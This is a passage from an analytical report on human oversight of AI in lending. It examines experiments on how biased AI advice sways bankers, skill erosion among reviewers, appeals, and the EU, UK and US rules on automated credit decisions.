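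The discriminatory AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not stop German professionals from preferring Germans. It is unclear why the fair AI removed the gender preference but not the nationality preference, since it ignored both characteristics.

So the discriminatory AI still influenced the professionals' decisions, even though they knew it was biased and often rejected its advice. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) cites a similar result outside lending. In a study by Rhue, people who labelled emotions stayed close to an algorithm's biased scores even after learning about its fairness problems. A warning label on an AI draft may therefore do little to protect applicants.

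### Results for the bankers, and what the interviews added

Without AI, the bankers did not discriminate significantly by gender, nationality or age, although the full sample did. They gave more weight to income than the human resources staff did. Bankers with an AI said they relied on it less, and they rated it less fair and less accurate.

Access to an AI did not improve the bankers' lending. The applicants they chose repaid an average of 109 points when the bankers worked alone, 107 with the fair AI and 110 with the discriminatory one. Following every recommendation would have brought in 115 points with the fair AI and 120 with the discriminatory one. These potential gains are probably too high, because the researchers trained the systems on the same group of applicants. The main results on bias combine both professions, so they can't show whether the discriminatory AI made bankers in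 particular treat women or Italians worse.

Thirteen participants later gave interviews, and seven of them joined group workshops. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms. One said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their employer had an organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI systems. They believed they could judge soft information, such as an applicant's performance in an interview, better than an AI. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

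Reviewers who see a discriminatory recommendation as company policy may not think it is their job to change it. In separate workshops on the results, 14 experts and eight Commission policymakers stressed the need to assess the real-world outcomes of decisions that people and AI make together. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that firms monitor these outcomes, let reviewers justify their overrides, and show reviewers data on their performance and biases.

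Early summaries of the experiment give a different impression. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), published by the unit that ran the study, said that people "largely ignored AI advice" in line with their discriminatory preferences. The conference paper likewise concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The final report, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), instead emphasised that participants were equally likely to follow either AI.

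Both descriptions fit the 55% figure, because the two systems had a small and roughly equal influence. But "largely ignored" could mislead readers into thinking the discriminatory AI did no harm. The claim about motives is also weaker than it sounds. Professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without an AI, so this effect doesn't show that they rejected the AI's advice out of prejudice.

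### Lu and Zhang's microloan experiment

Reviewers at a real lender did better. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information the evaluators had, whether they worked with a machine, and whether they saw an explanation of its recommendation. (Tian Lu also worked on the experiment about disagreement described earlier.)

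W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) describes two versions of an applicant's file. The short version contained 12 facts, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. The long version added about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use, alcohol and tobacco purchases, and how often the applicant visited places such as malls and hospitals.

| Who evaluated the applications | Information | Default rate |
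|---|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced AI | Its usual information | 12.8% |
| People | Long file | 10.6% |
| AI | Long file | 5.2% |
| People with the AI's recommendation and explanation | Long file | 3.1% |

People improved on the AI only when they had both a long file and an explanation. The default rate was then two fifths lower than with the AI alone.

The gap between men and women also shrank. The AI treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men because they play more. Lu and Zhang found that having both a long file and an explanation made evaluators rethink the case and connect the AI's reasons with facts the AI had overlooked. For example, an evaluator who saw that gaming had raised a man's score could check whether his income and past repayments supported that score.

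A lower default rate can hide wrong rejections, although showing reasons reduced these rejections in the later experiment by Wang and colleagues. The smaller gender gap is harder to interpret because it could mean more loans for women or fewer for men.

The evaluators may also have had a bias that happened to offset the machine's. If they favoured women, as those in Hu and colleagues' study did, their involvement would have narrowed a gap in men's favour whether or not they understood the explanations. Similarly, in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the AI's preference for men worked against the professionals' preference for women. A lender can't rely on biases offsetting each other, because reviewers who shared the machine's bias could widen the gap.

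### Why the results differ

The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Gaudeul and colleagues | Lu and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Volunteers playing for small sums | Real loan applicants |
| Reviewer's task | Choose one of two people | Approve or refuse a loan |
| Facts about each applicant | 6 | 12 or about 70 |
| Explanation | Grades for individual characteristics | The AI's reasons, in some versions |
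| Source of the AI's gender bias | Gender itself | Online gaming, which is more common among men |

The results may differ because the reviewers had different amounts of information. Explanations alone can't account for the difference, because both experiments provided them. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw only six facts, all of which the discriminatory AI had already used, so they could reject its grade but had little basis for choosing a better one. Lu and Zhang's evaluators also failed to improve on the machine when they had an explanation but only a short file.

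Incentives may also affect whether reviewers correct bias. In the repayment game, applicants recommended by the discriminatory AI repaid more than those recommended by the fair AI, so a banker who wanted a larger payment had no financial reason to correct the bias. At the microlender, evaluators reduced both the gender gap and the default rate, which suggests that the AI's reliance on gaming was partly a mistake about risk. If so, reviewers could make decisions fairer just by trying to be accurate. If this explanation is right, review works better against bias that costs the lender money than against bias that is profitable.

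Evaluators may also take more care with real borrowers than with strangers in a game worth a few euros. Neither experiment tested this separately. A bank could test it by giving its underwriters the same files twice, some weeks apart, once as an exercise and once mixed in with their real work, as long as it removed the test files before any decision took effect.

Evidence from hiring falls between the two results. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters who reviewed an AI's recommended candidates reduced but did not eliminate its gender bias. Recruiters who only searched manually produced less fair results than those who also used the recommendations.

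### Individual review and tests across many cases

Some unfair decisions come from a mistake about one person. A credit bureau might attach a stranger's unpaid debt to an applicant with the same name, much as the background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor. A test across thousands of loans could easily miss this, because such errors are rare and may affect every group equally. A reviewer who asks the applicant about the debt can find the error in a few minutes.

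A reviewer can use soft information, which is why *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the German research institute HIIG, describes human judgement as indispensable in ambiguous cases.

A reviewer's discretion can also hurt the applicant. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers systems that refer uncertain predictions to a lender. In a good outcome, the lender knows something that helps an applicant from a group about which there is little data. In the most troubling outcome, the model leans towards approval and the lender refuses. Deferral can make such a refusal more likely for members of these groups. If the model's predictions about recent immigrants are often uncertain, more of these applicants will depend on a reviewer's judgement, while the system approves similar local applicants automatically.

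Testing many cases can reveal patterns that individual review misses. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) describes a test in which researchers give a language model the same loan application several times, changing only the applicant's race, and compare the approvals and interest rates it recommends. An underwriter can't do this with a real applicant. But this kind of test can miss bias that comes from other details in the application. If a model relies on gaming purchases as a proxy for gender, changing "female" to "male" leaves those purchases the same, so the recommendation might not change.

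Comparing outcomes can uncover this kind of indirect bias, but the choice of outcome matters. Coots and colleagues point out that one group may have a lower approval rate because its members are less creditworthy on average. Default rates can mislead too. Suppose a lender estimates risk perfectly and approves everyone with less than a 10% chance of default. A group with many members just below that limit will default more often than a group with few, even though the lender treated both the same. Comparing profits largely avoids this problem, but it covers only people who received loans. *Mindsets and Management* (2025), which reviews research on machine-learning lending in low- and middle-income countries, found no research on the people these systems classify as not creditworthy.

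Lenders also can't always correct a bias they find. Coots and colleagues showed that including race and gender in the lending model they studied would correct its risk estimates, but American fair lending law forbids this.

A bank should test the final decisions as well as the drafts. Lu told ASU News that bias can come from the model, the person or the interaction between them. Suppose an AI recommends approving 70% of men and 70% of women, and reviewers then refuse 5% of the men it recommended and 10% of the women. The final approval rates are 66.5% and 63%. Testing the model alone would miss this gap, but the bank could find it by comparing how often reviewers overrode approvals for men and for women, and then examine those files to see whether the reviewers had good reasons.

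### What happens when applicants appeal

Appeals are suited to mistakes that reviewing an individual case can correct. On its customer page *Appeal against a decline decision*, the British bank TSB invites people to appeal if it refused them because of incorrect information or if their circumstances have changed. They must send supporting documents and appeal within 30 days of the decision. TSB's lending team looks at every appeal.

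An appeal can fail, and asking for a person to review a decision doesn't guarantee a fresh assessment. In one case before the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, the lender Zable had refused a man a credit card, then considered and rejected his appeal. Zable's privacy policy let applicants ask for a person to reconsider an automated decision, but they might have to provide more information first.

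An applicant who can't find out what went wrong will struggle to challenge it. In another Financial Ombudsman Service case, HSBC had refused a man further credit, and he complained that customers had to deal with automated systems "without human explanation or support". The investigator did not uphold his complaint, because HSBC had given him the main reason for its refusal. He then asked for a further review.

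Outside bodies may also have limited powers. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme can investigate administrative errors in a loan application, but usually not a bank's commercial judgement. It could therefore investigate whether a bank used the wrong person's credit record, but probably not whether the bank gave gaming purchases too much weight.

These cases and procedures show that people can challenge refusals, including automated ones, but not how often they succeed. A high success rate could also be misleading. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people, of whom 50 appeal and 40 win. The success rate is 80%, but the lender has corrected only 4% of its mistakes. It could help more people by finding out what caused the mistake behind each successful appeal. If one applicant was refused because a credit bureau had merged two people's records, the lender can search its other refusals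 for the same fault, including those of people who never appealed.

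## Do reviewers keep the expertise that review depends on?

To find out why a bank wrongly refused someone credit, an employee has to know how the bank should have decided. People learn this largely by making such decisions themselves. Suppose an underwriter once approved a building firm with healthy profits, then discovered that customers had never paid for half of the work. She will check every builder's accounts for unpaid invoices from then on. If an AI system writes the credit memos, she may lose the habit, and a colleague who joins later may never acquire it.

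Bainbridge made a similar point about automated plants in 1983. The people monitoring them had often learned the job by running a plant by hand, and their successors would not have that experience.

The worry combines three claims, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others:

- Experienced reviewers lose skills they once had.
- New staff never gain those skills.
- Firms don't notice either problem until the system fails or disappears.

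If only new staff were affected, for example, a bank could have good reviewers for 20 years and then run out of them.

### An accounting firm that gave up its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed case in finance. It describes a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees that kept other companies' books. The firm's work included recording how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value. This is difficult in the firm's country because tax rules and accounting rules often give different figures. A company might write off €10,000 of a machine's value in its accounts and €25,000 on its tax return, and the accountant has to track the difference for years.

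In 2008 the firm bought software that did these calculations, kept up with changes in the law and produced reports laid out like the tax office's form. The accountants were still legally responsible for the reports. In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that had no function for this task, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets.

Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of figures. The old software had recorded them automatically, and one accountant said they hadn't known it needed doing. The firm had to bring in consultants from the software's maker to trace the errors and correct the tax reports.

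Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a circle:

1. The task is tedious and hard. Learning to do it well takes years, while software brings relief immediately.
2. The software is almost never wrong, so the accountants assume that all is well. They stop following its calculations, keeping up with tax law and checking its reports. One accountant pasted the software's suggested answers straight into her replies to the tax office.
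3. Their skills fade, but the reports are still correct, so nobody notices.
4. Doing the task by hand would now be even harder, which makes them rely on the software more.
5. Managers see good results and don't insist on training.

The firm had taken some precautions. It sent one accountant to outside courses to learn the rules and teach the others, but it neither required the others to attend outside training nor tested what they knew. That accountant left soon after the firm stopped using the software. The software could also show how it had reached each figure, but the accountants rarely looked. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this feature may have increased the accountants' reliance on the software, because they knew an explanation was there if they needed one. Links from an AI draft to its source documents could have the same effect.

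The case rests on 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss of skill themselves. They were recalling events from years earlier, and nobody had ever tested their skills. Two of the four had joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never learned the finer points, so the case mixes lost skills with skills people never gained.

The case shows what happened when the accountants had to do the work without the software. The software was also so reliable that the case can't show whether they would have missed errors in its reports, and a bank that relies on human review needs to know both.

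### Medical evidence: endoscopists with and without AI

The strongest measurements come from medicine. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of her skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. (This differs from the detection rate for AI drafts, because nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma.)

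Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The endoscopists still did some examinations without it, depending on the date. In the three months before the system was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

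This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that differed between the two groups.

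The centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

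Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. The endoscopists still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and the number they did without it was only about a fifth lower than before. Three months is also a short time to lose skills built over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when they had to work without AI.

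Two other studies found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a less well-established measure. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) studied a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. The study covered 53 endoscopists over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

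| Study | Endoscopists | When they worked without AI | Results without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | On days when the AI was off | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | After the AI was removed | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 inexperienced | After the AI was removed | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53 | In rooms without AI | Rose among those with high rates at the start, no significant change among the others |

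Neither change in the Norwegian study was statistically significant. The experienced group's result is compatible with anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The inexperienced group did the final examinations an average of about 17 months after the first ones, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Okumura and colleagues' study has the same problem over a longer period, although an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called its result reassuring.

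Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, disappearing some time after the AI is removed. If so, a bank whose AI system broke down for a day might get careless work from its underwriters but would not have to retrain them. However, all of these studies measured how well people search by themselves, not how well they check an AI's conclusions.

### Are new accountants still getting the training?

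Evidence on junior hiring in UK accounting is mixed. *PwC Aims To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs Amid AI Development* (Mousicos, 2025) reported a planned reduction at PwC's UK firm. A year later, PwC said it had hired about 1,300 entry-level recruits, roughly as many as the year before. Its UK chief executive, Marco Amitrano, blamed the flat hiring of the past year or two on economic instability and low investment, and denied that AI was reducing the number of young people the firm hired, according to *PwC chief* (Harris-Davison, 2026). But if the 2025 intake already included the cut, similar hiring in 2026 means the cut has lasted.

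*How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) attributes reported smaller graduate intakes at Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC to both AI and the weak economy. AI and the economy have also slowed graduate departures after training, so the firms may have fewer places to fill. In *'AI is not killing all these jobs'*, LinkedIn's UK head told Koopman (2026) that AI was not the main cause of the wider hiring slump, which is worst in London.

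Hiring at PwC's American firm offers a slightly better clue. *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job* (Stan, 2026) reports that the firm is hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants but more data scientists. A weak economy alone would probably have reduced hiring of all three. But clients may be buying more data work, and an employer's own account is weak evidence of why its hiring changed.

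A better test would use payroll records to compare junior hiring for work that AI now drafts with junior hiring for other work at the same firm in the same year. The economy would affect both, so a larger fall in hiring for AI-drafted work would be easier to attribute to AI. These reports cover accounting and consulting firms, so they may not reflect junior hiring in banks and investment research.

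Hiring figures also don't show what recruits learn. A firm could take on 1,300 graduates and have them approve AI drafts all day, or take on 1,000 and train them better. All four large firms told Ward-Brennan that they had recently overhauled their training programmes or were doing so, but that doesn't show whether the new programmes work.

An experiment outside finance suggests how beginners might learn less when they have AI help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) had participants solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. People who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. The researchers randomly varied the cost of asking, not who asked, so the difference may be partly because people with less aptitude for the puzzles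 wanted more help.

The experiment also supports the claim that firms may not notice. Predictions based on participants' results with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. A manager who judges a junior underwriter by the quality of her AI-assisted memos could make the same mistake.

### Reasons to worry less

Some skills stop being useful, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note that few people mind when drivers of automatic cars forget how to change gear. The accounting firm got seven years of accurate reports and saved a lot of time before its managers removed the software. In a later article, Rinta-Kahila (2024) writes that the accounting manager still considered such software highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. Nobody has worked out whether the time saved was worth more than the errors and the retraining.

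A firm can safely lose a skill if it no longer needs anyone to judge the result and could replace the system quickly. The accounting firm met neither condition. Its accountants had to vouch for the reports, and it depended on one supplier for knowledge that its own staff had lost. A bank can probably let its underwriters forget how to calculate a debt ratio by hand, but they still have to know which definition of earnings to use in it.

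AI might also teach. A junior accountant who proposes an account for a payment could immediately get a correction with a reason, instead of waiting perhaps a week for a busy senior to reply. The Norwegian study offers only limited support for this. The inexperienced endoscopists found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI, up from 31.9%, but almost none of the improvement remained after the AI was removed, when the results were adjusted for differences between the endoscopists. That system pointed at growths without explaining anything, so a system designed to teach could do better.

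Reviewers may also see more cases. An underwriter who writes three memos a week sees about 150 borrowers a year. If reviewing a draft takes a quarter as long as writing one, she could see 600. She would see unusual businesses more often, but she would know each business less well, and she wouldn't learn for years which loans went bad.

If the AI handles the easy cases, the remaining ones may suit experienced staff better than beginners. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment with 40 sales agents in which an AI chatbot filtered out uninterested customers. The skilled agents benefited most, while the less skilled ones became slower because they were left with harder customers. The review contrasts this with AI that helps people while they work, which tends to benefit novices more. A bank that sends only doubtful loans to human reviewers may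 therefore also have to give trainees some easy ones.

### What has anyone tried?

| Measure | Where people tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist learns the rules and teaches the rest | The accounting firm, before 2015 | The others' skills faded, and the specialist left |
| Explanations built into the software | The accounting firm, before 2015 | Accountants rarely used them |
| Compulsory courses and a return to manual work | The accounting firm, after 2015 | Skills were clearly improving by mid-2017 |
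| Regular work without AI | Two of the colonoscopy studies | Unaided results fell in one and held up or improved in the other |
| A higher cost for asking AI for help | Wu and colleagues' puzzles | People asked less often |

None of these tested whether the measure preserves skill in finance. At the accounting firm, the effect of the courses can't be separated from the effect of having to do the work again.

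Periodic unaided work, the most obvious remedy, may be more useful for finding out whether skills are fading than for preserving them. The Polish endoscopists did plenty of it and their results still fell. Suppose an underwriter needs six hours to write a memo and two to review a draft. If she writes one memo in 20 herself, the 20 take her 44 hours instead of 40. The bank should choose at random which memos she writes, since she may otherwise pick the easy ones, and someone who doesn't know which memos had AI help should grade them.

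A second proposal is that reviewers form their own judgement before they see the draft. Green mentions this as a promising way to improve decisions. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying similar techniques that make people think before they accept a machine's answer, as a way to protect against skill loss. Wu and colleagues' finding about independent effort makes the idea plausible, but they did not test the order in which people see information.

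Judging a ledger entry before seeing the AI's draft would take little time, but an underwriter who reaches a full judgement on a business loan has done most of the work the AI was meant to save. As a compromise, she could read the borrower's accounts and write down a provisional decision, the main risk and the earnings figure she would use, then open the draft. That would at least make her choose a definition of earnings before she saw the AI's.

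### A study that would settle the matter

Existing data can't show whether reviewers keep their expertise. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that records of AI use cover many workers but mostly show them using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which firms use AI.

A large bank could run a trial that does both. It would randomly assign new underwriters to three groups for three years. One group would write its own memos, another would review AI drafts, and the third would record a judgement before opening each AI draft. Every six months, every underwriter would write a memo without AI and review a set of drafts with seeded errors. These tests would use old loans whose outcomes the bank already knows, and they would have to count false corrections as well as missed errors.

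Experienced underwriters would need a separate trial, because they have skills to lose. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each person works both with and without AI, in random order. That design is suited to studying a temporary loss of attention but not a lasting change in skill, which would carry over from one period to the next. The bank could tell these apart by testing underwriters on their first day without AI and again two weeks later, since a quick recovery would point to a temporary loss of attention.

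To learn whether firms notice the problem, the bank could ask managers to predict each underwriter's score before every test.

The trial would need about 57 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two groups, if underwriters' detection rates had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, which is only a guess. The bank would need more people to allow for those who leave, and more again if it assigned whole teams to each group to stop colleagues in different groups from helping each other. A firm with PwC's UK intake could recruit enough people in a year. It would be harder to keep one group writing memos without AI for three years while everyone else at the bank had it.

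## What the law requires and who answers for the decision

Suppose a bank refuses a man a €15,000 loan for a new kitchen. An AI system drafted the refusal, and an underwriter signed it off after glancing at the summary. The man earns enough to repay the loan, but half of his income comes from short contracts and the system counted only his salary. He might ask whether the law required the bank to have a person consider his case properly, and who has to correct the mistake. The answers depend on where he lives and, in late 2026, on which laws have started to apply.

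### When a decision counts as automated in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

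If an underwriter takes a real part in the decision, Article 22 does not apply. Otherwise, the lender needs one of the exceptions and usually has to have a person review the decision afterwards if the applicant asks.

Firms could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the system proposes. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

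The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give her one because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

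*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) takes the ruling to mean that a decision is still automated whenever a person merely accepts the system's recommendation. That goes further than the judgment, which concerned a score that one company passed to another. When a bank uses its own AI system, no separate credit bureau is involved. But the judges were also worried about firms circumventing Article 22, and a token signature on an in-house draft would also do that. A Dutch appeal court took a similar view outside finance in April 2023, eight months before the judgment, when it found that Uber had not shown that its employees played more than a symbolic part in dismissing drivers. A bank would therefore be unwise to assume that its underwriters' signatures are enough to keep its decisions outside Article 22.

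The refusal rate for applicants with low scores is also an imperfect guide to whether anyone reviewed their cases. An underwriter who investigates every low score and nearly always agrees with it produces the same rate as one who never opens the file. To show that its underwriters take part in the decisions, a bank needs a record of what they did.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change. The existing article applies until the EU adopts an amendment.

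### The right to a person under the Consumer Credit Directive

The man with the kitchen loan may have an easier route under Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the EU's new consumer credit law. It applies whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so he doesn't have to prove that the underwriter contributed nothing. He can ask the bank for a clear explanation of the assessment, tell it about his contract work, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. When the bank refuses him, it must tell him that it used automated processing and how he can contest the result.

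Article 18 sets no standard for the review. It doesn't require the reviewer to be a different employee, spend a minimum amount of time, or look at the documents before seeing the AI draft. The directive also doesn't cover business loans, mortgages or loans above €100,000.

*Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 48* (2023) required member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. But consumers have to rely on national law, and many countries were late in transposing the directive. The Cyprus News Agency's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* reports that the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to notify it of full transposition. Belgium, one of the 23, adopted its act on 9 July 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *New European rules on consumer credit transposed into Belgian law*.

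### The AI Act's oversight duties have not started

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it evaluates a person's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. The human oversight rule in *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias.

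Awareness may not achieve much. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed fair and biased advice alike, although they knew which they were getting. Article 14 also doesn't specify how long a person should have for each case. Article 26 requires the lender to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could read "support" as including time, but this isn't explicit in the article.

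The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, moved the starting date of these duties for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Older summaries of the Act still give the earlier date. Systems already in use by the new date will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and does not change its design could use it for years without having to comply with Article 14.

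The Act's rule on staff training already applies, but the same regulation weakened it. Firms now have to take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough.

Many AI drafts in banking fall outside the high-risk category. The rule covers people's creditworthiness, so it does not include a memo on a loan to a company. The European Commission's *Essential Services* also excludes systems that only value the property securing a loan or only monitor borrowers after the bank has lent the money.

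In one of its examples from public benefits, the Commission exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for an official, partly because the official must review the relevant information before deciding. A lender might make the same argument about a tool that summarises a mortgage applicant's bank statements, though it could still fail because the Act allows no such exemption for systems that profile people. The exemption is also based on the assumption that someone with a summary will go back to the documents, which a busy underwriter may not do.

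### American guidance leaves out generative AI

In April 2026, three American banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis of a model by objective people with the right expertise, enough independence, and enough standing in the bank to get things changed.

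This demanding standard applies to models, not individual loan files. A bank could have excellent experts examine its default model every year while its underwriters approved every draft unread. The guidance gives underwriters a smaller role. They should understand the model's limitations, and their feedback can help improve it. The Federal Reserve also recommends comparing a model's results with actual outcomes. If the model's design relies heavily on expert judgement, this comparison helps test that judgement too. A bank could also compare its underwriters' overrides with actual outcomes.

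Generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, calls them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a default score from an ordinary machine-learning model but not the AI-written memo that explains the score. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks must still manage these tools under the general expectations for risk management.

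The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The regulators planned to ask banks and others for information about AI, and in July 2026 the consulting firm CRA still described this request as planned in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*.

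American applicants have a firmer right to reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender that refuses a consumer credit must give him the specific principal reasons or tell him that he can ask for them. Telling him that his score was too low isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If a person made the decision by judgement, the reasons must relate to the factors she actually reviewed.

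This is a problem for an underwriter who signs AI drafts unread, because she hasn't reviewed any factors. If the system refused the kitchen loan because of irregular deposits but wrote that the man's debts were too high, the bank would send him a false reason. A reviewer who checks only whether the refusal is sensible could miss this, so she also has to check where the reason came from. But the bank doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against him. It might accurately tell him that his income was the reason without revealing that it had left out the contracts.

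For investment firms, the main supervision rule comes from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Qualified supervisors must review the firm's transactions and keep written evidence of the review, though the firm can focus on riskier ones. A supervisor must also approve most advertising and mass mailings to retail investors in advance. In a 2024 notice, FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A newsletter drafted by AI therefore needs the same approval as one written by an employee.

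### Britain lets the machine decide first

The UK inherited Article 22 from the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This definition is clearer than the EU's about who counts as a reviewer, but it matters less because a lender can now automate most decisions without relying on a contract or consent. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnic origin.

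The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and let him respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British bank could therefore let its AI refuse the kitchen loan without human review, provided that a person is available to intervene afterwards.

This suits anyone who thinks that accurate systems should decide and people should handle the exceptions. It also saves the underwriter from signing drafts just to satisfy the law. The disadvantage is that wrongly refused applicants who don't ask for a review get no help, however good the reviewers are.

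### Working conditions that give a reviewer influence

None of these laws fully specifies what a reviewer needs in order to influence a decision. Züger and colleagues, most of them at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, investigated this for German consumer credit. They held a discussion with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt advisers and staff of SCHUFA and the German financial regulator.

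The lenders' systems rated each loan application green, yellow or red. Green meant that the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red meant that she should refuse it. Yellow applications went to a risk analyst, who could decide largely independently of the system.

Züger and colleagues found that the analyst's degree of freedom mattered, because reassessing an application differs from confirming a recommendation. Reviewers also had to understand the system. Its recommendations came from fixed rules, not machine learning, yet some staff called them AI, and some experts greatly overestimated what the system could do. Bonuses, promotions and the bank's treatment of mistakes affected how much risk people took. Someone who fears serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation.

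The bank also needed a way to handle unusual cases. One adviser described a man who had accepted severance pay ten months before his pension began. The money easily covered the gap, but the system treated him as having no income. Another interviewee recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave, which staff processed by hand because it didn't fit the standard form. Staff discretion can also hurt applicants. An adviser complained that colleagues sometimes refused a sound business customer because another firm in the same industry had once defaulted.

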